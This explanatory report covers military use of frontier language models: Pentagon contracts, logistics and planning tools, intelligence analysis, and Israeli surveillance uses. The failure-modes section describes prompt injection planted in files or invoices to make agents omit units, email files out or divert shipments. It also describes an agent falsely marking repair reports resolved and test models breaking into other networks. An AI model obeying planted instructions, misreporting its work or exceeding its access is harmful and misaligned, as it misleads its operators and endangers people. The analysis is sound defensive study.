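# Military use of frontier language models: which applications raise the most safety concern and how they are contested

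## How language models entered military use, and how to compare the risks

Armed forces use large language models for office work, logistics, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, code or actions in response to instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and their developers built them mainly for civilian customers. Military use became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) broke with Anthropic over which uses a developer may rule out. Much of the public evidence comes from the United States, partly because court cases there revealed contracts and internal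 papers.

In the simplest use, a person types a question and reads the answer. An agent is a language model given tools, such as a database or an email account, so that it can carry out a series of steps without an instruction for each. If a supply clerk wants to know which trucks need new tyres, a model without tools can work only from the text the clerk pastes in, while an agent can search the maintenance records, compare them with the stock list and place the order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, draws the same distinction. The distinction matters for safety because an agent's mistake may have effects before anyone notices it.

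### How a model reaches a military user

The developer supplies the trained model, a contractor or cloud company installs it on a government network, and staff use it through other software. In one such arrangement, dating from November 2024, Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, the data-analysis company Palantir built them into its AI Platform, and Amazon Web Services provided the computing, according to the press release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). The system was rated Impact Level 6, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). The Pentagon requires that rating for cloud services that store information classified as secret. An analyst on such a network works in Palantir's software and doesn't need to know which model produces the answers.

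Other staff got access in much the same way. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said that the combatant commands, which run US operations in a region or field of warfare, used an Army workspace powered by Ask Sage. It said the wider department used models embedded in its data platforms, including Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software.

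Once a contractor has installed the model, the developer can no longer see how it is used. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model deployed on Pentagon systems, and that it cannot read what users type. The deployed model does not change with use, so correcting it means training a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before they approve it, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. Anthropic therefore has no technical means on these networks to enforce its usage policy, the contractual rules on what the model may be used for. An advantage for the military is that the supplier cannot switch off the software during an operation. The drawback is that the engineers who know the model best learn about its failures only if the customer reports them.

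### From trials to the 2025 contracts

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year, Fortune (2024) still described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests. A Pentagon group called Task Force Lima spent almost 18 months studying the technology's reliability and value, and in December 2024 approved it subject to technical guardrails and procedural precautions (Breaking Defense, *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). The Marine Corps was more wary, and its guidance that autumn instructed personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

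In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built only for national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) advertised better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data, along with fewer refusals when users supply classified material. On commercial Claude, monitoring software can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene as it happens. The monitor on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. According to the district court, it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

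A much broader programme followed in June 2025, when CDAO awarded an agreement to OpenAI. In July it announced three more, with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million. All four were prototype "other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that these let the Pentagon fund research and prototypes without following all the regulations that govern traditional contracts.

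The ceiling is a poor guide to actual spending. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement record last modified in March 2026, still listed a total of about $2.0 million, although the end date had moved to June 2027. Money paid under classified or separate agreements might not appear there.

At first the public learned little about the work. CDAO spoke of "agentic AI workflows", chains of tasks that AI agents carry out. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the programme would support, though it had earlier named intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection as areas where it wanted AI, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). OpenAI mentioned the analysis of purchasing data and "proactive cyber defense", according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI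 Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Anthropic promised working prototypes fine-tuned (given further training) on Pentagon data.

More detail came out in September 2026, after journalists sued for the contract papers and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes prototypes intended for purposes from logistics and military intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The companies also took on a good deal of advisory work. They would brief the Pentagon on model performance, comment on its AI strategy and join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated situation. The Pentagon could give them test data and brief them on operations, threats and future plans.

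The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies' forecasts so far have too little evidence and focus too much on speculative dangers, and she wants independent assessors instead. The conflict is real, because a company that hopes to sell the next model has a reason to describe its risks favorably. But to do better, independent assessors would need access to test results that only the developers have.

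The papers also listed "autonomous systems" as an area for which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, argued that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the developers say they have placed on military use, including for autonomous weapons. The wording alone does not show whether she is right, because "autonomous systems" could cover a cargo drone as well as a weapon, and the government blacked out its descriptions of the products it later added to the agreements.

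One of those amendments, dated 27 February 2026, allows OpenAI to place its own engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government withheld the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. Anthropic's part in the programme was ending at the time. In May the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven other companies, according to DW. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists eight, including Oracle. A Pentagon official told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply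 chain risk*).

The change of suppliers limits what one can infer from the court record, because the findings about what a developer can see and control concern Anthropic's deployments. Vincent noted that suppliers, installation methods and security levels differ between Pentagon systems. OpenAI's engineers work beside military users, so they may see things that Anthropic could not.

### How the models fail

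A language model builds its answers from patterns in its training data, so it can produce statements that fit those patterns but are false. Engineers call these hallucinations. Breaking Defense noted that they range from outright falsehoods to subtle distortions. The subtle ones are harder to catch. For example, a reader who looks up a made-up report number will find nothing, but a wrong date in an otherwise accurate summary looks like the correct dates around it.

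A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. Two analysts may give it the same report and get different answers because one asks whether a convoy is military and the other asks what the convoy might be carrying. Each sees only one answer, so neither can tell that another wording would have changed it. Asking the question in several ways exposes the problem but takes time.

Prompt injection, in which an adversary hides instructions in material the model will process, exploits another weakness. The model receives both its orders and that material as text, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. An adversary can plant a sentence in a web page or file that the other side is likely to collect, telling the model to leave a certain unit out of any summary. If the model is an agent with access to email, the sentence might instead tell it to send files to an outside address.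 In a March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", though he was warning about tampering by the supplier. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model, but prompt injection requires no access to the model.

The last type of failure occurs when training produces a model whose goals differ from what its developers or user intended. An agent ordered to clear a backlog of equipment reports might mark them all as resolved without any equipment being repaired. The parties before the district court did not dispute that models can produce responses at odds with their trainers' goals, or that the risk rises when models act with little or no human supervision. In comments to The Intercept, Khlaaf pointed to a more serious example, the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic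 that semi-autonomous models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. Such a failure can be harder to spot than an invented fact because each step may be technically competent.

Much then depends on whether the person who receives the output checks it carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A system that is usually right encourages this bias, because users' checks rarely find errors and come to seem like wasted effort.

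Having a person in the process is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. In a 2024 press release reprinted by TechPowerUp, Palantir and Anthropic promised to help officials make time-sensitive decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. But someone with formal authority may only be confirming a finished choice. To actually decide, they need the underlying evidence, time to weigh it and a practical chance to choose otherwise. An officer who has to clear sixty recommendations in an hour has one minute for each, and extra time would not help much if the screen shows the conclusions without the evidence.

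### Five questions for comparing applications

Any of these failures can occur in any application, from a memo to an air strike, but the consequences differ enormously. Five questions help to compare them.

1. How directly does the output lead to force? A summary of emails is many human steps away from a weapon. A list of proposed targets is perhaps one or two steps away.

2. Can a person check it in the time available? The Marine Corps rule of verifying every output works for a report due on Friday. It is much harder to follow when a missile is approaching, or when the model produces more than its users can read.

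3. Can an error be undone? A clerk can cancel an order. Nobody can reverse a death, and a leaked file stays leaked.

4. Does existing law limit the use? Since January 2026 the Pentagon's policy has been to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, a term that allows every use the law does not forbid. Where a contract contains no further limit, a gap in the law is also a gap in the contract. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, considered the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate to begin with and warned that the Trump administration might weaken them further.

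5. Can anyone outside see failures? Congress, the courts, journalists and developers can respond only to what reaches them. In the case of the 2025 contracts it took a lawsuit to obtain even redacted papers.

The answers cannot be combined into a single score. An attack plan may lead directly to force but still allow a week for checking. Surveillance may involve no force and still do lasting harm, because the people affected never learn of it and so cannot complain.

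Translating a supply manual is an easy case. Suppose an army uses a language model to translate the parts manual for vehicles received from an ally. The model might invent a part number or confuse two units of measurement. Such an error is far removed from the use of force, and the likely result is a wrong delivery and a truck that stays in the workshop. The unit has time to check the translation. A mechanic who reads both languages can compare the pages, and a simple program can confirm that every number in the original appears in the translation. The unit can return a wrong part. Ordinary purchasing and safety rules apply, and they were adequate for human translators, who also make mistakes. People outside the office can notice failures too, because the supplier receives an order for a part that does not exist.

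Even here the answers vary from page to page. A wrong tyre size causes a week's delay, but a wrong crane load limit could kill someone, so the safety pages should have a human translator or a second full check.

The risks also depend on how an army uses the translation. If an agent translates a parts manual and then orders the parts itself, someone has to check the translation before the order goes out, or no one will notice a mistake until the parts arrive. The US Army has already used generative AI for a related job with more at stake. Breaking Defense reported that the Army used it to turn the text of presidential orders to send American equipment to Ukraine into entries in its tracking system. A clerk can correct a wrong entry there as easily as a wrong part number, if someone finds it before the shipment leaves.

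## Office work, logistics and planning on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the portal where Pentagon staff use commercial language models for everyday work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three models are approved for sensitive data but not classified data. The Pentagon also planned to add Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic.

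Staff can chat with a model, search the web, or upload files and ask questions about them, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). For questions about files, the software picks out passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the question. This makes the model less likely to invent facts. But if the software misses a relevant passage, such as an exception on page 90 of a contract, the model will answer as though the exception did not exist.

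The number of users has grown quickly. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million in June 2026, up from 80,000 AI users in December. By September the total was 1.7 million, and about 500,000 of them used the models nearly every day, according to a senior official quoted in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure, so the officials were probably counting different things. Many users are occasional. By May, 1.3 million people had sent about 57 million prompts, an average of roughly 44 each in five months.

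Most of the work is administrative, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, often cites the reports that Congress demands, which numbered about 1,400 in 2020. He said a model could draft one in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time, Fortune (2026) reported. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), his subordinate Jacob Glassman said a short-staffed team had used the portal for such a report and that the team called it their best in five years. Glassman did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot check the team's assessment by comparing it with earlier ones. He also doubted that the Pentagon would ever have hard metrics for all the time saved.

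Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September 2026 described different experiences. One uses AI wherever possible and refuses to look at staff work that has not gone through a model at least once. The other warned against overselling the technology. This official pays for Claude at home and finishes in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the same official could not build agents, connect other software to the models or have a model work inside an email inbox.

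The complaint about agents is odd, because Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them in two weeks. Access may differ between offices, or most of the 100,000 may be little more than saved instructions. More capable agents would need more computing power, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the conference Harper covered that the department already lacks capacity.

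### Parts, contracts and transport

Much of the AI in military logistics is not a language model. Forecasting how many fuel pumps a fleet will need is mainly a job for statistical software trained on past orders and repairs. Language models are more useful for text such as contracts, manuals, requests and status reports. An Army contracting office at Fort Hood in Texas, for example, uses generative AI to speed up its work.

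The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for the armed services, set a goal of 85% accuracy in its planned support by September 2026. Its forecasts depend on stock and repair records that contain mistakes. Adarryl Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, told colleagues not to wait for perfect data, since people already make decisions with imperfect data. That is a fair point, but a clerk who knows that one depot always reports its stock two weeks late will allow for the delay. A model will do so only if someone gives it that information or the delay shows in its data.

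The most detailed public account of wartime use comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide and evacuates the wounded. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command put data scientists on its operations floor, beside the staff who direct the movements. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said in Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026) that they built about 33 apps in two weeks. The apps ran in Maven Smart System, not on GenAI.mil. One read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect transport, such as cables about changes in which countries allowed US aircraft to fly over them. The team then added data on flights and cargo, so that each morning the commander could ask the tool what had happened in the last 24 hours and get an answer in about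 15 seconds, a task that used to take four or five people hours.

Samuelson wanted a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, which the team then improved with feedback from users. Feedback works well for errors that users can see, such as the cable tool wrongly including a cable about a trade fair. But if the tool leaves out a cable about a country closing its airspace, the summary still looks complete, and nobody reports the error until a flight plan fails.

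### One order, step by step

Suppose an Army maintenance company has eight trucks with worn front brakes. A mechanic types a message asking for two front brake chambers per truck "before the convoy on the 14th". A model turns the message into a formal request with a part number, quantity, delivery date and priority. An agent then searches nearby depots for the part, finds none, reads a supplier's contract and drafts an order. A supply sergeant approves the order, and a transport planner books space on a truck.

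If the model invents a part number, the catalogue software will reject it at once. If it enters 1,600 chambers instead of 16, the order will probably exceed a spending limit. The planner's software should also reject a load that is too heavy for the vehicle.

Now suppose the model enters the number of the rear brake chamber. The part exists, the price is about right and the description mentions brakes, so the catalogue accepts it and the sergeant signs. The mechanic would have noticed the error immediately but does not see the finished order. Someone discovers it when they open the box, and by then the convoy may have left without the trucks. A request for eight chambers instead of 16, or a delivery date of the 14th of the following month, would get through in the same way.

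The agent may also misread the contract, for example by taking a delivery time of 30 working days as 30 calendar days. The sergeant could find the mistake by opening the contract, but few people would do that for a small order. The wrong order may also affect later ones, because it enters the record of past demand and the forecasting software may then predict that the fleet needs more rear chambers.

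Automatic checks catch impossible values much better than plausible wrong ones. Before an order goes out, showing it to the mechanic next to the original message would help. This takes perhaps a minute per order, but with thousands of orders a day, someone will be tempted to skip it.

### Drafting plans for operations

A course of action is a proposed plan for a mission that sets out which units do what, where and when. Staff officers usually prepare several and the commander chooses one. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, announced a project called Thunderforge to automate much of this work. Scale AI, a company that prepares data and builds AI applications, leads it with Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril. The first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, according to Defense One (2025).

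Thunderforge's language models draft plans and orders. The software also plays out each course of action in an automated wargame and compares the advantages and risks, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The programme's leader, Bryce Goodman, argued in Breaking Defense (2025) that military planning relies on decades-old methods that are too slow for modern war. An official at Indo-Pacific Command later said the command would use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

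Scale AI advertises 36% faster planning in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which promotes an eBook about the project. *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", with output at least as good as that of control groups. This is still a vendor's claim, because the organisation's name, the number of teams and the method of grading are not given.

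*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a small test at the US Army's staff college that compared 14 students working by the usual method with two students using AI agents. Both groups did a mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what its orders require before it draws up courses of action. One agent read the orders and listed tasks, resources and risks. A second analysed the enemy and the terrain, a third combined the results, and a fourth turned them into slides. The 14 students finished in about five hours and the pair using agents in two, or about 70 person-hours compared with four.

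The agents' briefing was 60% equivalent to the students', or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. Some of their written mission statements were clearer than the students'. But the briefing lacked risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley blamed on gaps in the instructions. The fourth agent could not have caught the omission, because it received only the other agents' output, not the original orders. This was a single trial on one scenario, and "equivalence" measures how closely the agents' work resembled the students', not whether it was correct. The agents also ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which are now well out of date.

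The US Air Force has run larger tests in a series called DASH, which gave software teams about two weeks to build planning tools. The published results do not separate language models from other kinds of AI. In the second test, planners had to work out how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. One tool proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

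The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the tools were as accurate as people. It reported that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid and that a single correction would have raised that rate above 90%. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody can read that many in an hour, so in practice other software would have to pick the few that a person sees.

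In the third test, in September 2025, the best tool produced plans in under a minute and 97% of them were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The organisers saw no hallucinations. This is the strongest published evidence for AI planning, but it compares the best of the tools from seven teams with typical human performance. Air Force training also does not usually cover this kind of scenario, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) noted. The simulation did not fully include weather, the factor behind the infrared error in the previous test, so people added its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

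These planning tools are much closer to the use of force than tools that fill in travel forms. A course of action in the second DASH test matched particular weapons to particular targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that goes further. Scale AI has compared today's tools to "clever junior staffers" who summarise emails and draft memos, and wants agents that plan, test and carry out complex actions faster than a human staff can. Each of these steps shifts people's work from writing to approving.

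### Are these the safest military uses?

Supporters have a good case for using AI for office work and ordinary supply. People can usually check the output and undo an error, as with the translated parts manual. Even an operational plan may go through weeks of review before anyone acts on it. Judging by the DASH results, refusing AI also has a drawback if it means relying on human plans that fail half the time.

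The case assumes that people do the checking. Glassman said that the Pentagon had lost "some really, really good people" to resignations, that the war had added work, and that staff were under pressure to use AI. If one answer in a thousand contained an error that nobody caught, the 57 million prompts sent by May would have left 57,000 errors, most of them trivial. But one model may misread a regulation the same way in hundreds of offices, whereas clerks tend to make different mistakes. Once someone finds a shared error, though, the Pentagon can warn every office at once.

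Over time, staff may also lose the ability to check a model's work. Weist and Kepley acknowledged that junior officers who hand their analysis to a model may never learn to do it, but argued that good use frees officers from rote work, leaving more time to frame problems and make ethical judgements. An experiment that lasted a few hours cannot settle this. The officers most likely to benefit are those who already learned the rote work by doing it. After a few years of 15-second summaries, Transportation Command could have nobody who recognises a wrong total, unless staff still sometimes compile the summary by hand.

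Supply data can also give away plans. Solis (2026) points out in *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage* that a request for supplies reveals what a unit intends to do. One order for aviation fuel reveals little, but a month of orders for fuel, blood and bridge parts at the same port could reveal an offensive. Each order may be unclassified and therefore allowed on GenAI.mil, where saved chats and uploaded files would collect them in one place. Poor tools create another risk of leaks. The official who works 12 times faster at home did not say what that work involved, but a gap of that size gives staff a strong reason to move documents off the protected network.

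Hostile text can reach these systems because logistics depends on outside documents, including quotations, invoices and web pages. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, warned that enemies could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". A prompt injection in an invoice could divert a shipment if the model that reads it can also place orders. The functions that the frustrated official wanted would save time but make such an attack more dangerous. The Pentagon could limit the danger by letting agents read outside documents but requiring a person to approve anything they send.

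The most serious objection is that supply decisions shape operations. A Pentagon research official told DefenseScoop (2026) that AI planning tools should help a commander decide whether there is enough logistical support to begin the next operation. Reed said that AI lets his command offer options sooner to US Strategic Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal, so its commander can develop his own scheme of manoeuvre faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026). That commander, Admiral Richard Correll, promised to keep a person in the loop for decisions about nuclear capabilities. In conventional operations too, a person may make every decision about force and still rely on a wrong supply figure. If a summary says a brigade has nine days of fuel when it has five, the commander may order an advance that leaves the brigade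 stranded. A fuel officer could catch the mistake by checking the depot's own count, if someone asks for that check before the advance begins.

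## Foreign intelligence analysis and cyber operations

Intelligence analysts use intercepted calls, satellite images, informants' reports and public sources to work out what a foreign government or armed group is doing and what it may do next. They rarely have a simple way to check a doubtful claim, because the people who know the truth are trying to hide it. Their main product is the assessment, a written judgement that should include its basis and the analyst's level of confidence.

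Language models can help at every stage of intelligence analysis. They translate and summarise, and they let an analyst search intercepted messages by asking a question, whereas older software needed the right keyword. They can also link reports, such as an informant's account and a tapped phone call that both describe a meeting at the same garage, and draft the assessment. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli model developer AI21 Labs, thinks the key benefit is retrieving facts scattered across many sources. An officer could ask whether two people had ever met, he said in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

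### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose an army intercepts a call in which a shopkeeper says, "My cousin thinks they'll move the rockets on Thursday, but he says that every week." A model translates the call and summarises the day's intercepts. The summary reads, "Rockets are expected to move on Thursday," and omits that the prediction came from the shopkeeper's cousin, who makes it every week. An analyst in a hurry writes that the group will probably move rockets on Thursday, and cites the summary. A colleague who later sees both the summary and the assessment may count them as two reports, although both come from one call.

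The assessment left out who made the claim and how much he knew. The model invented nothing, so anyone who checked the words "rockets" and "Thursday" against the call would find both.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured this kind of error in journalism, where reporters question large document sets much as analysts do. It tested three AI tools on up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok, with questions ranging from very broad to very specific. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages for its answers.

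The tools' more common errors were adding confident interpretations that the documents did not support and presenting someone's opinion as fact. A senator's view at a hearing, for instance, became a statement of fact about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. The test was small, a single researcher labelled the errors, and the models date from the summer of 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The type of error is a more useful finding than the percentages, because a routine check of names and dates would miss it.

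NotebookLM's lower rate suggests that software should cite a passage for every claim. Citations help only if someone opens the cited passages, and attempts to trace a claim to its source can fail. *Where did you get that?* (2025) tested ways of linking each sentence of a summary to its source sentences. The failures it lists for machine summaries of cyber threat reports include sentences that had no source because the model had hallucinated them.

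### Tests on intelligence reports

Researchers outside government cannot publish tests on classified material, so they use public reports. For *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) collected 415 reports from 122 publishers on subjects such as wars, sanctions and disinformation. A language model wrote 5,525 questions about the reports, with answers. The researchers then tested 15 search systems and six open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the models.

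Every search system put a passage from the right report among its first ten results at least 93% of the time. Finding the exact passage was harder. Keyword matching did about as well at this as the best newer systems, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used it to build the test. Answering remained difficult even when the models received the correct passages, and questions that called for an inference or a judgement about risk were the hardest. Such questions are a large part of an analyst's job but made up less than a fifth of the test.

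Checking the answers was not straightforward either. Three analysts scored the same 100 question-answer pairs, and all three gave the same score for faithfulness to the source passages in only 58% of cases. They mostly disagreed about whether an answer was good or merely acceptable, but an intelligence assessment can depend on differences that small, such as "may" becoming "will probably".

Language models have been tested more in cyber threat intelligence, the study of who attacks computer networks and how, than in other fields. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of a model extracting every requested detail from one paragraph of a report. Models had more trouble with full-length reports, partly because these can contradict themselves, for example by listing a malicious email as the method of attack in one place and calling the method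 unknown in another. A model can give each answer a confidence score, but the user cannot tell whether an answer scored 0.9 deserves more trust than one scored 0.2.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, criticised earlier tests for using multiple-choice questions, which analysts rarely meet at work. Their test follows an analyst through three stages: choosing which reports deserve attention, searching for more, and drafting. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), models in an evaluation with those stages could produce structured drafts in the first two, but none wrote an acceptable final report on hard questions such as who was behind a complex attack.

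The survey also sets out the requirements for a finished intelligence product: every claim has a traceable source, the stated confidence is justified, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors and planted material. None of the systems in the papers it reviewed fully met that standard. The strongest current models would probably do better than those tested, but the test material was written for publication, which makes it much easier to interpret than a noisy phone call in dialect.

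### Israel's commercial and home-built models

The most detailed public accounts of language models in wartime intelligence concern Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, drew on internal company data and interviews. It reported that the Israeli military's use of AI from the two companies in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The size of the increase is hard to interpret without knowing the level of use before the war, which may have been very low.

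An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He said he relied on it to search long texts quickly, for example to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document or a passage where people gave each other directions. Officers could then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems.

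The same officer, or another, had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. A longer version of the investigation, the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, adds that the system once misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. A person's profile showed when each intercepted call took place and who was on it, but an analyst needed an extra step to hear the audio or read a translated transcript. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, can make up text, including violent rhetoric. The company data did not show which OpenAI models the military used, so it is unclear whether Whisper was among them.

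Mistranslation is an old problem. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook with a picture of a bulldozer, and Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. According to the AI Incident Database, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

The Israeli military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated call used to identify a target. It said that analysts examine targets independently, together with senior officers, and that AI tools make intelligence "more accurate and more effective" and have helped to minimise civilian casualties many times. It declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI. A review by an Arabic speaker should catch most bad translations, but the mistakes an officer described suggest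 that reviewers missed some or staff skipped the review.

Israel also began to build its own model. Unit 8200, its main electronic intelligence unit, had asked OpenAI for direct access so it could put a model on its closed network. OpenAI refused, according to +972 Magazine, which investigated the project with Local Call and the Guardian. Existing models also could not handle spoken Arabic dialects, only formal Arabic. The unit therefore trained a model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly by intercepting Palestinians' conversations. Reservists with jobs at technology companies helped. Even a call about waiting outside a school was useful, because so little spoken Arabic exists in written form.

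The model was meant to answer questions about particular people. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using it. The evidence of harm therefore comes from smaller language models that the unit already had. One searched for words that indicated "troublemaking", and the army used others to predict who might throw stones at soldiers.

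These tools also let commanders in the West Bank read intercepts in Hebrew without going through the unit's language centres, and choose people to arrest from a growing list. One source said that a division commander sometimes just wanted 100 arrests a month. Israeli sources considered the number of arrests there a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy. Vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which is imprisonment without charge or trial for six months at a time. A more accurate model would not solve the problem of the number of arrests, and it might give grounds for suspecting more people.

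Most of these sources were anonymous, although the officer who led the project had described it in a public lecture. The military did not answer the reporters' specific questions and said only that its use of technology follows "a rigorous process led by professionals" to ensure the greatest possible accuracy.

### Microsoft withdraws some services

Microsoft first publicly acknowledged its part in the war in May 2025, according to Fortune. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 kept a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare airstrikes and had shaped operations in Gaza and the West Bank, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company said its standard terms of service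 prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services of a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote that reviewers had examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, but not the customer's data, because the company protects customers' privacy. They found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

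Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The contract terms already banned mass surveillance, but the ban had no visible effect until insiders spoke to journalists. The unit had apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August story. Sources said it planned to transfer the calls to Amazon Web Services, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this.

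The withdrawal therefore hindered the unit but did not end the surveillance. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The company could, however, turn off the services it provided, whereas Anthropic cannot turn off a model running on the Pentagon's networks.

### More intelligence, weaker evidence

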